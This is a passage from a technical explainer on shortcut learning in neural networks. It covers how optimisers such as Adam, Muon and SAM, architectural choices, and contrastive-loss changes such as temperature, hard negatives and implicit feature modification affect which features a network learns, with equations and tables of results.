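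### Why Adam can find a bent boundary

Adam also weakens the preference for strong features, though by a different mechanism from Muon's. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with gradient descent at classifying points in a plane. One class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster.

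When a hidden unit responds to the two clusters on the right, both pull its weights to the right, but one pulls them up and the other down, so the vertical pulls largely cancel. If the remaining gradient is 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically, gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far to the right as up. As the unit turns to the right, the vertical gradient shrinks further. In the end every unit points left or right, and the boundary is a straight line.

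Adam without its averaging over time reduces to sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. It moves the weights as far up as to the right, even though the vertical gradient is only a hundredth the size of the horizontal one. Units that start out tilted slightly upwards end up pointing diagonally up, and those tilted downwards end up pointing diagonally down. Together, these units produce a bent boundary. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a simplified loss. In an experiment with 5,000 examples, ordinary cross-entropy and full Adam, the boundaries had the same shapes, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

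The differences were larger when a shortcut learned in training failed on the test images. In one experiment, a two-layer network learned to separate handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s. Each training image had a small patch in the corner, red for 0s and green for the other digits. When the colours were swapped at test time, the network trained with SGD scored 66.6% and the one trained with Adam scored 86.0%. The SGD network's predictions also matched a linear model's on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, so the Adam network had learned a less linear rule.

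Vasudeva and colleagues also used Dominoes images in which the photograph always determined the label and the digit matched the label in 95% of the training images. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Classifier and test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, complete images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Original classifier, digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| New final layer trained on balanced images, complete images | 71.0% | 84.7% |

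With Adam, the representation carried more usable information about the photograph. But the original classifier still failed on most images in the worst group, so changing the optimiser was no substitute for refitting the final layer. This helps explain why Shah and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks relied only on the simplest feature, regardless of the optimiser. Their test measured which feature the networks' predictions depended on, not what information the representations contained.

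Adam also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. On a version of Qiu and colleagues' artificial data, it strengthened the core feature in the representation and weakened the shortcut. The correlation between a refitted final layer's predictions and the core feature rose from 0.51 with SGD to 0.87 with Adam, while the predictions' correlation with the shortcut fell from 0.78 to 0.36.

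### When learning one thing at a time helps

Dragutinović and colleagues argue that the preference for strong features can also protect a network from a shortcut. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit, so the pixel and the handwriting each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network with SGD or Muon and tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated a different digit.

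At the pixel's default brightness, SGD relied on the handwriting alone for much longer than Muon did. When handwriting and pixel conflicted, the final SGD network mostly followed the handwriting, while the final Muon network mostly followed the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD at this brightness. As the pixel's brightness increased, Muon overtook SGD. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

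The comparison across brightness levels used each network's highest accuracy at any point in training, so a practitioner would need some images without the shortcut to know when to stop training. Linear probes found both features in the last hidden layer under both optimisers, so the choice of optimiser changed how the network used the features but not whether its representation contained them.

Two further experiments tested whether networks find a structure that several tasks share. In the routing task, a linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven input codes and sent its answers through seven output layers. The correct mapping was the same for all 49 combinations of input code and output layer, but training covered only 14 of them.

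Both SGD and spectral gradient descent fitted the training combinations perfectly, but only SGD produced the right answers for the other 35. A mapping shared by all combinations receives gradients from all of them, which makes it a strong component that SGD learns quickly. Spectral gradient descent removes that advantage, and the network learned the combinations more separately. The shared layer had a much higher effective rank than it did with SGD, where it used only the four dimensions the task requires.

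In the cycle task, a small Transformer predicted the next number in sequences that moved around a circle of eight numbers by a fixed skip. The training sequences moved forward by 1, 2 or 3, or back by 1 or 3. The researchers then tested the model on sequences that moved back by 2. The Transformer trained with SGD predicted these nearly as well as sequences that moved forward by 2, while the one trained with Muon predicted them poorly.

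This second result is fragile. SGD also failed when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation, or added the fully connected layers that most Transformers have. Adam, like Muon, failed in the original set-up. The experiment shows that Muon can miss a shared rule that SGD finds, but it is weak evidence about standard Transformers.

### Why both papers can be right

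Some of the apparent disagreement between the studies arises because the strength of the shortcut differs between their datasets. In the linear theory, if the handwriting has a strength of 4 and the pixel a strength of 1, gradient descent has learned almost all of the handwriting and almost none of the pixel at time 1.5, while spectral gradient descent has given them equal weight at time 1. Gradient descent is therefore safer in this case if training stops early. If a brighter pixel has a strength of 4 and the handwriting a strength of 1, gradient descent learns the pixel first, so the equal weights from spectral gradient descent are an improvement.

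The coloured digits in the Muon study belong to the second case. Vasudeva and colleagues found that colour accounted for the dominant components of the images and shape for the weaker ones. The digits in Dominoes are also much easier for a network than the photographs. The pixel used by Dragutinović and colleagues belongs to the first case when it is dim and to the second when it is bright.

The linear theory does not fully explain these experiments. It predicts that the optimisers eventually reach the same solution, but in a run of 100 passes through the data, the SGD network's accuracy on the conflicting images levelled off without the pixel taking over. The researchers also inferred the features' strengths from the networks' behaviour, since nobody knows how to measure them directly in a nonlinear network.

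A short training run with SGD can indicate which case applies. If the network's early predictions follow the core feature on images where the features conflict, SGD with early stopping is a reasonable choice. If they follow the shortcut, Adam or Muon is worth trying, followed by training a new final layer on balanced images. The representation needs probing in either case, because the Dominoes and bright-pixel experiments differed in whether the optimiser changed it.

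### Learning rate and sharpness-aware minimisation

In the linear theory, raising the learning rate speeds up every component by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of learning. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues found that rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length doesn't equalise the components either.

The strongest feature also limits how high the learning rate can go. Simon and colleagues give the example of a loss with two features,

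$$L = (1 - a_1^2)^2 + (1 - 10^{-6} a_2^2)^2.$$

Once the network has learned the first feature, a learning rate above 1/4 makes that feature's weight unstable. Yet at a rate of 1/4, a small weight on the second feature grows by only about one part in a million per step. These calculations leave out random variation between batches, which may also affect what SGD learns at high learning rates.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes the point at which the optimiser computes the gradient. It first takes a small step uphill from the current weights $w$ to

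$$\tilde{w} = w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert},$$

where $\rho$ is the length of that step. It then computes the gradient at $\tilde{w}$ and uses it to update $w$. Its inventors wanted to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that it also helps networks learn harder features.

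SAM weights the training examples more evenly, and it slows further learning of features that the network already represents well. The first effect works against gradient starvation. Suppose a stamped photograph has a margin of 5 and an exception has a margin of 0. Under cross-entropy, the exception's gradient factor is 75 times as large as the photograph's. If SAM's uphill step lowers both margins by 2, the ratio falls to about 19, so the network can still learn something from the photograph it already classifies confidently.

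Springer and colleagues compared SAM with SGD on four datasets, using linear probes trained on balanced images. They defined the easy feature as the one with the lower probe error under SGD. On Waterbirds this was the bird, probably because the network was pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the probes' error rates.

| Dataset | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
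|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| MNIST digits with CIFAR photographs | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| MNIST digits with clothing images | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

With SAM, results for the hard feature improved on every dataset, but by more than three percentage points only on CelebA. On Waterbirds and the clothing images, the improvement was about as large as the variation between runs. SAM also computes two gradients for every update, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. These results justify trying SAM on a labelled dataset with several useful features, but not relying on it to remove a shortcut.

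### Contrastive encoders

The comparisons of SGD, Adam, Muon and SAM described here all used networks trained to predict known targets, so they are weak evidence about contrastive encoders. Simon and colleagues did study contrastive training, but they used SGD for SimCLR and, for the other two losses, LARS, which adjusts the step size for each layer. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the loss.

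Their theory does suggest a way to help weak features. If $F$ contains the embeddings of a batch, one could multiply the gradient with respect to those embeddings by

$$(F^\top F + \alpha I)^{-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. This would shrink the gradient along directions in which the embeddings already vary a lot, and so favour the directions that have barely grown. Simon and colleagues proposed this to make training faster and did not test it. It could bring out the dog in a stamped photograph sooner, but it could equally amplify noise or another unwanted feature.

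The supervised results also may not carry over to unsupervised learning. Once an encoder can detect a stamp that nearly identifies each picture, little gradient remains under any optimiser. Learning all features at the same rate would therefore help only if the encoder had learned something about the dog before then.

A direct test would be to train SimCLR on the stamped photographs with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuning the learning rate for each. Probing for the digit and the dog throughout training, and comparing the encoders both at equal loss and at the end, would show whether the optimiser changes which features the encoder keeps or only how soon it learns them.

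## Choosing the architecture

A neural network is biased towards simple functions even before training. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this using networks with random weights. If nearly every setting of the weights produces a simple function, training will usually end on a simple one too, whichever optimiser is used.

### The complexity of untrained networks

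The researchers began with fully connected networks that take two numbers as input. They drew the weights at random, computed the output at every point of a regular grid and displayed the results as a greyscale image. Simple functions give smooth images, while very complex ones look like noise. To quantify this, they decomposed each image into waves and averaged the frequencies $k$, weighting each by its strength $\tilde f(k)$:

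$$C = \frac{\sum_k \tilde f(k)\,k}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}.$$

An image made of equal parts of frequency 1 and frequency 9 has a complexity of 5. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and one on how well the outputs compress, closely agreed with this frequency-based measure.

The results depended heavily on the activation function. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Almost all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh (an S-shaped curve), Gaussian or sine activations, the functions' complexity rose steeply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger.

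Part of the reason is that scaling affects each function differently. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten but leaves the shape the same, because $\max(0, 10x) = 10\max(0, x)$. By contrast, $\tanh(10x)$ is much steeper than $\tanh(x)$, and $\sin(10x)$ oscillates ten times as fast as $\sin(x)$.

| Architectural choice | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
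|---|---|
| ReLU | Low complexity at any depth and weight size |
| Smooth variants of ReLU, such as GELU | Low complexity, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| More units per layer | None |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's values to a standard mean and spread) | Removes the effect of weight size |
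| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | Very low complexity at any depth |
| Multiplying internal values together, as attention does | Raises complexity |

Transformers combine parts that raise complexity with parts that lower it. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2, each with new random weights, and found that the sequences were fairly repetitive. Replacing the model's usual GELU activations with ReLU made the sequences simpler, and using tanh or sine made them more complex.

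### From untrained to trained networks

These preferences carried over to training. In one task, networks had to add up a list of whole numbers, divide by $M$ and decide whether the remainder was at most $M/2$. The smaller $M$ is, the faster the correct answer alternates as the sum grows. A ReLU network succeeded on new examples for $M = 10$, the easiest version, but for $M = 7$ and $M = 4$ it could perfectly fit only the training examples. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions once the researchers multiplied the input to each activation by a suitable factor $\alpha$, which had to be larger for the harder versions.

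The same factor, $\alpha$, changed which of two features a network used. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and the network had to predict a number that both the digit and the colour indicated. At small values of $\alpha$, the network favoured colour, the simpler feature. Accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate value and then fell. Finding that value requires images with randomly coloured bands.

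To remove the preference for simplicity entirely, Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless. They also started an ordinary network from a complex function, and training still did not produce a complex solution. The starting function therefore does not account for all of the architecture's influence. Most of this evidence comes from small networks, and Teney and colleagues do not rule out a further bias from gradient descent.

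### Learning the activation function

If the activation function controls the bias, we should be able to find a better one for each task. Teney and Jiang represented the activation function as a line through about 50 adjustable points and trained it in two nested loops. The inner loop trains a network from new random weights while the activation function stays fixed. The outer loop then adjusts the activation function to reduce the network's loss on held-out data. They wanted an activation function that would work well in any later training run.

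On four standard image classification datasets, a search for activation functions that started from ReLU found a function close to GELU. A search that started from zero found wave-like functions that performed about equally well. The learned functions barely beat ReLU on these datasets.

The gains were larger on tasks where small changes in the input can change the answer abruptly:

- **Predicting a number from an image.** When networks had to output the class number itself, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, rose from 53.1% with ReLU to 57.2%.
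- **Tabular data.** Across 16 datasets, learned activations closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees. The best level of complexity varied, and ReLU did well on some of the datasets.
- **Arithmetic.** On modular addition, networks learned to answer new examples about ten times as fast. A single activation function trained on 22 arithmetic tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

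The shortcut experiment used images that pair a digit with a photograph, like those in Dominoes. The ReLU network used only the digit, so it scored 10% (chance) when only the photograph was informative. An activation function trained to favour photographs made the network rely more on the photograph, but with enough further training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit.

The search also needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Anyone with such images could use them to train a new final layer, which takes far less computation than training a network for every update of the activation function. Teney and Jiang describe the method as a tool for exploration and did not try it on large models.

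### Depth and nonlinearity

Shortcut bias, which is how much more a model relies on a shortcut than the best possible classifier would, also depends on the network's depth. Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected networks on their artificial data, with a shortcut that was slightly less predictive than the core feature but amplified 64 times as much. The bias grew as they added layers.

The activation function also affected the bias when the starting weights and the data were kept the same. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias.

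This seems to contradict the earlier gradient starvation example, where a linear classifier drew 94% of its margin from the digit. There, the two features coincided in every photograph, so the data could not show which was better. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the features often disagree and the classes overlap, so a linear classifier trained for long enough reaches the same best weighting however strongly each feature is amplified.

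The depth result also shows that complexity is only part of an architecture's bias. In Teney and colleagues' measurements, random ReLU networks stayed just as simple when layers were added, but adding layers made trained ReLU networks rely more on the shortcut. The two features in the experiment with trained networks were equally simple and differed only in amplification.

### The neural tangent kernel

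Hermann and colleagues explain the effect of nonlinearity with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how learning from one example changes a network's output on another. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ it is

$$k(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x'),$$

where $f$ is the output and $\nabla_w f(x)$ lists how strongly each weight affects it. If the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, $k$ is large, and a training step that raises the output for $x'$ also raises it for $x$. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training.

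For a whole training set, the kernel is a matrix $K$ with one row and one column per example. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are patterns of outputs across the examples that $K$ only rescales, each by its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. With squared error and outputs that start at zero, the error along each pattern shrinks independently:

$$\langle v_i,\, y - f \rangle = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i,\, y \rangle.$$

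Here $y$ contains the labels, $f$ contains the outputs, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. At $\eta = 1$, the network removes 99% of the error by time 1.15 for a pattern with eigenvalue 4, and by time 4.6 for one with eigenvalue 1. A pattern's eigenvalue is large when the examples that share it reinforce one another. If training on any photograph with a 3 pushes the outputs for all the others with a 3 towards "dog", the network learns that pattern quickly.

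Availability enters through the inputs. For a wide linear network, the kernel is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs. In the artificial data this is approximately

$$x \cdot x' = \alpha_s^2\, z_s z_s' + \alpha_c^2\, z_c z_c',$$

where $z$ is a feature's value and $\alpha$ is now its amplification. Amplifying the shortcut four times multiplies its contribution by 16, so the network learns it sooner.

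That accounts for speed, but linear networks also learn amplified features sooner. To explain the lasting bias, Hermann and colleagues analysed data in which each class forms a tight cluster. The linear kernel then has only one pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue. In their analysis, changing a feature's availability makes the whole prediction larger or smaller but can't change its shape. An approximate version of the ReLU kernel has two such patterns, and changing the availability alters how the prediction mixes them. They prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature if

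$$\alpha_s\, \mu_s > \alpha_c\, \mu_c,$$

where $\mu$ is again the distance of a feature's class centres from zero. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 ($\mu = 1.28$), a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 ($\mu = 1.04$) wins once it is about 1.24 times as amplified. With a predictivity of only 0.6, it would have to be about five times as amplified.

The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative of the analysed quantity, so the theorem predicts the direction of the bias much better than its size. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer and doesn't explain why depth makes the bias worse.

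### Shortcuts as the kernel's strongest patterns

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object that real examples are too scattered for the assumption of tight clusters. They define a network's features as the kernel's own patterns, called eigenfunctions when the data are continuous. Their theory covers linear networks and data that fall into groups, such as dogs with a 3 and dogs with an 8. If the centres of the groups are perpendicular, the eigenvalue for group $k$ and its weight in the fully trained network are

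$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the group's share of the data, $\lVert \mu_k \rVert$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within groups.

Suppose dogs with a 3 and trucks with an 8 each make up 47.5% of the photographs, and the two exceptional groups, dogs with an 8 and trucks with a 3, each make up 2.5%. Suppose also that all centres are at distance 1.

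| | Common group | Exceptional group |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue, variance 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.125 |
| Final weight, variance 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Final weight, variance 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.96 |

With a within-group variance of 0.1, the network learns the common groups 4.6 times as fast and still weights them about four times as heavily at the end. With almost no variance, the final weights are nearly equal, so the variance within groups causes faster learning to become a lasting preference.

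Lim and colleagues then checked the idea on a pretrained ResNet-18. They measured availability by how well a labelling of the images aligned with the kernel's strongest patterns. On Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the shortcut scored higher than the true labels, but the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which weakens this evidence. A better test used digits with a patch in the corner, where enlarging the patch from 1 to 7 pixels wide raised the availability score in a small ReLU network.

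The researchers point out several limits. The theory covers only linear networks, and the result about learning speed also assumes infinite width. Eigenvalues don't always predict which features dominate after training, because a group whose centre is further from zero has a larger eigenvalue but can have a smaller final weight. The availability score can also miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

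### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention instead of convolution to combine information from all of them. Studies disagree about whether this makes it more or less prone to shortcuts than a convolutional network.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to every training image, in a position that depended on the class, and tested the networks on images without the square. On all four datasets, which included MNIST and CIFAR-10, vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least, with fully connected networks in between. The shortcut was the square's position, which convolutional filters are poorly suited to detect because they work the same way everywhere in the image, so the result may not apply to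 other shortcuts.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, used texture as the shortcut instead. When texture strongly predicted the shape to be recognised, a small convolutional network and a small transformer both relied on it. On images where texture and shape conflicted, the convolutional network classified the shape correctly in 5.6% of cases and the transformer in 3.8%.

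In a second experiment, the networks first learned textured digits and then trained briefly on data that favoured the texture shortcut. The table shows accuracy on conflicting images.

| Texture matched the digit in early training | Small convolutional network | Small attention network |
|---|---|---|
| In 25% of images | 63.3% | 95.4% |
| In all images | 3.2% | 48.0% |

Here the attention network did much better. The effect of architecture therefore ranged from about 2 percentage points in one task to 45 in another, and the better architecture also differed between tasks.

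Pretraining may explain some of the disagreement. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) found that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks on three benchmarks, provided they had been pretrained on enough data. They attribute this to transformers generalising better from the examples that contradict the shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that training from scratch made shortcut learning worse, and that transformers did better with AdamW, a version of Adam, while convolutional networks did better with SGD. A comparison that uses the same optimiser for both can therefore favour one architecture.

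### Architecture or training recipe?

Published models usually differ in training as well as architecture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), the convolutional networks were trained with random crops alone, while the transformers were also trained on mixed images. The paper therefore compares models only within each family.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison by testing one architecture with two training recipes. They removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, and suppressed texture by smoothing away fine detail.

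| | Accuracy kept without local shape | Accuracy kept without texture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) | 60.6% | 91.0% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT (the standard vision transformer) | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| DeiT (a transformer with a different recipe) | 73.0% | 92.6% |
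| CLIP's vision transformer | 75.8% | 94.9% |
| People | 76.3% | 97.9% |

The modern recipe, with stronger augmentation, stronger regularisation and longer training, raised ResNet-50's score without local shape by 34 points. The standard vision transformer scored only 2 points higher than this retrained ResNet-50, with more than three times as many weights. This small difference is consistent with an older result by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, who found that replacing convolution with self-attention did not substantially change texture bias. However, EfficientNet's low score suggests that architecture or capacity can still matter.

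Some of the recipe's benefit could come from augmentations that resemble the test, such as Cutout, which hides parts of an image. A high score also doesn't mean that a network avoids shortcuts, because a network that recognised photographs by a tiny watermark could still find it after the pieces of the image had been shuffled.

Shortcuts in natural images affect both convolutional networks and transformers. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found small sets of image frequencies, about 5% of the total, that were enough for a ResNet or a transformer to recognise a class. ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary pictures of window screens, but 94% when only the selected frequencies remained. According to *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), a vision transformer could also use frequencies selected for a ResNet-18,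 which suggests that these shortcuts come largely from the data.

Relying on such frequencies did not always hurt accuracy. CCT, a compact transformer, relied on them most. It was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ordinary images but scored 57.7% on corrupted ones, compared with ResNet-50's 48.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts are harmless when images keep their texture and the network has also learned other features. On cartoons, paintings and other renditions, networks did worse on the classes with shortcuts than on the rest.

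### What to change in practice

For photographs, a pretrained network with a modern training recipe is the best starting point. The choice between convolution and attention matters less. For training from scratch on a small dataset, a convolutional network is safer, especially if the shortcut has a fixed position. With extensive pretraining, a vision transformer is at least as good.

Tanh or Gaussian activations are worth trying in a small network trained from scratch, with the factor $\alpha$ tuned on images where the features conflict. The evidence that they reduce shortcut learning comes from simple artificial images, so ReLU or GELU remains the sensible default for image classification. Reducing depth lowers shortcut bias in artificial data, but a shallow network may be unable to recognise a dog. Extra width increases a representation's capacity without changing the preference for simple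 functions.

Hermann and Lampinen's check of untrained networks could also help compare candidate architectures. An architecture is a better candidate if the dog starts out nearly as easy to decode as the digit, although none of these studies tested this as a way to choose an architecture. After training, probing several layers helps because *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* reports that networks trained from scratch tended to lose the core feature in their later layers, though transformers did so less.

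No architecture tested here makes up for a training set in which the shortcut always works. Park and colleagues added textures to CIFAR-10 images and trained linear classifiers on seven fixed representations of them, including those from ResNets, vision transformers and CLIP. When the texture in the training images matched the object only as often as chance, the classifiers averaged 56.9% accuracy on images where texture and object conflicted. When it always matched, they averaged 11.4% and predicted the class paired with the texture 85.5% of the time.

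## Changing the contrastive loss

When no augmentation or change of data removes an easy feature, or when a later task also needs that feature, the remaining option in contrastive training is to change the loss. Some changes only alter which feature the encoder learns. Others let it learn a hard feature as well as the easy one, but most of these need labels, extra networks or more computation.

### Lower temperatures and harder negatives

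The simplest change is to make the contrastive task harder. A lower temperature puts more weight on the negatives whose embeddings are most similar to the anchor's. Hard negative sampling has a similar effect because it draws these negatives more often, to a degree set by a parameter β.

Suppose an encoder represents only the numeral on each photograph, and 100 of 1,000 negatives have the same numeral as the anchor. These 100 have a similarity of 1 to the anchor, and the others have a similarity of 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the 100 receive 45% of the total push away from the anchor. At 0.1, they receive 99.96%. The encoder can push them away only by learning something other than the numeral, such as the dog.

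Robinson and colleagues tested both methods on Trifeature, leaving out the colour augmentations so that colour could serve as an easy feature. With a high temperature or a small β, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Lowering the temperature or raising β improved shape and texture but made colour worse. The same pattern appeared with photographs stamped with digits, where the digit was the easy feature. When the task was too easy, a linear probe recognised the photographed objects less accurately after training than before. The evidence that colour got worse is weaker, because colour accuracy fluctuated a lot during single training runs.

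Later experiments did not always find a trade-off. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, trained SimCLR at three temperatures on Trifeature, CelebA faces and CIFAR-MNIST, which adds a handwritten digit to each CIFAR-10 photograph as a fourth colour channel. The table shows linear probe accuracy in per cent.

| Feature | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, colour | 100 | 100 | 100 |
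| Trifeature, texture | 91 | 99 | 92 |
| Trifeature, shape | 66 | 81 | 44 |
| CelebA, smiling | 75 | 63 | 63 |
| CelebA, gender | 94 | 72 | 71 |
| CIFAR-MNIST, digit | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| CIFAR-MNIST, photograph | 29 | 10 | 10 |

Colour accuracy stayed at 100% at every temperature, and shape accuracy was highest at the middle one. On the faces, the lowest temperature was best for every attribute. On CIFAR-MNIST, where guessing gives 10%, changing the temperature recovered only a little information about the photograph. Temperature is therefore worth tuning with a probe for each feature, but it does little against a strong shortcut.

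### Why a feature held constant disappears

Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2 explains why harder negatives can damage an easy feature. It covers the extreme case in which the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share the same value of some feature, although that value can change between comparisons. For example, one batch might contain only photographs stamped with a 7, and the next only ones stamped with a 3. As in their result that an optimal encoder can suppress a feature, they assume that every feature is spread uniformly over a sphere and that there are infinitely many negatives. Every encoder that minimises the loss then suppresses that shared feature.

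1. Among the photographs with a 7, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss by using some other feature. It gives the two views of each picture the same representation and spreads the pictures evenly over the whole sphere.
2. The same is true of the photographs with a 3. One encoder can do both, so an encoder that minimises the average loss must do as well as possible on each numeral separately.
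3. An even spread is the only arrangement that minimises the distribution term. The 7s therefore cover the whole sphere evenly, and so do the 3s. The representations have the same distribution whatever the numeral, so no probe can recover it.

The loss now penalizes the encoder for representing the digit, because any information about the digit would make the 7s cluster in one part of the sphere, which raises the loss.

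Real batches mix numerals, and even a low temperature only approximates the extreme case, so the size of the damage depends on how much of the training signal comes from matching negatives. Tonmoy's audio clips, in which actors repeated the same few sentences, are a natural example. After 150 training steps, emotion recognition had risen by about six points for every point lost on spoken keywords. Between 150 and 400 steps, it rose by only about two points for every keyword point lost, so the shorter run gave the better trade-off.

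### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification to avoid this trade-off. The method computes the loss twice for each anchor, once as usual and once after shifting the other embeddings to make the anchor's task as hard as possible, and averages the two. The first loss rewards the encoder for using the features it already relies on, and the second rewards it for learning others.

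Let $v$ be the anchor's embedding, with length 1, $v^+$ the positive's and $v_i^-$ those of the negatives. An imaginary adversary can move each of the others by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. To find the most damaging direction, take the gradients of InfoNCE:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i^-} = p_i\,\frac{v}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v^+} = -(1 - p^+)\,\frac{v}{\tau},$$

where $p_i$ and $p^+$ are the shares of negative $i$ and of the positive. Both gradients lie along the anchor. The loss depends on each embedding only through its similarity to the anchor, so this direction stays the same as the embedding moves. The worst shift is therefore a straight step of length $\varepsilon$:

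$$v_i^- \to v_i^- + \varepsilon v, \qquad v^+ \to v^+ - \varepsilon v.$$

Because $v \cdot v = 1$, the step raises every negative similarity by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the positive one by $\varepsilon$. After division by the temperature, the positive's logit falls by $\varepsilon/\tau$ and each negative's rises by $\varepsilon/\tau$:

$$L_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}.$$

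Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.9 to its positive and 0.1 to a single negative, and the temperature is 0.1. The ordinary loss is $\log(1 + e^{-8})$, or about 0.0003. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the similarities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss rises to $\log(1 + e^{-6})$, or about 0.0025. The gradient also becomes about seven times as large, so the encoder again learns from a pair it had already solved.

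The formula also suggests that the method will help against weak shortcuts but do little against marks that identify almost every picture. The modified loss equals the ordinary loss with every negative counted $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times, which is 7.4 times in this example. In the earlier calculation about shared bits, that cancels about three bits of an easy feature. With 1,024 candidates, the remaining loss rises from 0.03 to 0.21 nats if the encoder reads a random 15-bit code, but only from 0.001 to 0.007 nats if it reads a 20-bit code.

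Robinson and colleagues illustrated the shifts by finding the real photograph closest to each shifted embedding. For one photograph of a car, after a shift of 0.1 the closest photograph showed a different car with a similar pose and colour. At 0.2 the pose and colour changed, and at 1 the type of vehicle changed too. So the shifts can alter high-level properties, which would be very hard to do by editing pixels. The method takes two lines of code and adds no noticeable computation.

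On Trifeature, it improved probe accuracy for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. On photographs stamped with digits, it improved object recognition only slightly and did not harm digit recognition.

The gains on natural images were small. Linear probe accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% with MoCo on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It rose from 91.8% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.0% to 70.3% on CIFAR-100. These gains were consistent across datasets and values of $\varepsilon$, but they do not measure how much suppression the method removed, because no shortcut had been deliberately added to the images.

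The medical results were more mixed. The researchers trained encoders on lung scans from 9,180 people in a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Linear models on the frozen representations predicted how much air each person could force out in one second. The modified loss raised the share of variance they explained from 0.566 to 0.615. For breathlessness, graded on a five-point scale, accuracy was 50.4% with the standard loss and at best 50.6% with the modified one. Robinson and colleagues note that not all the gains were statistically significant.

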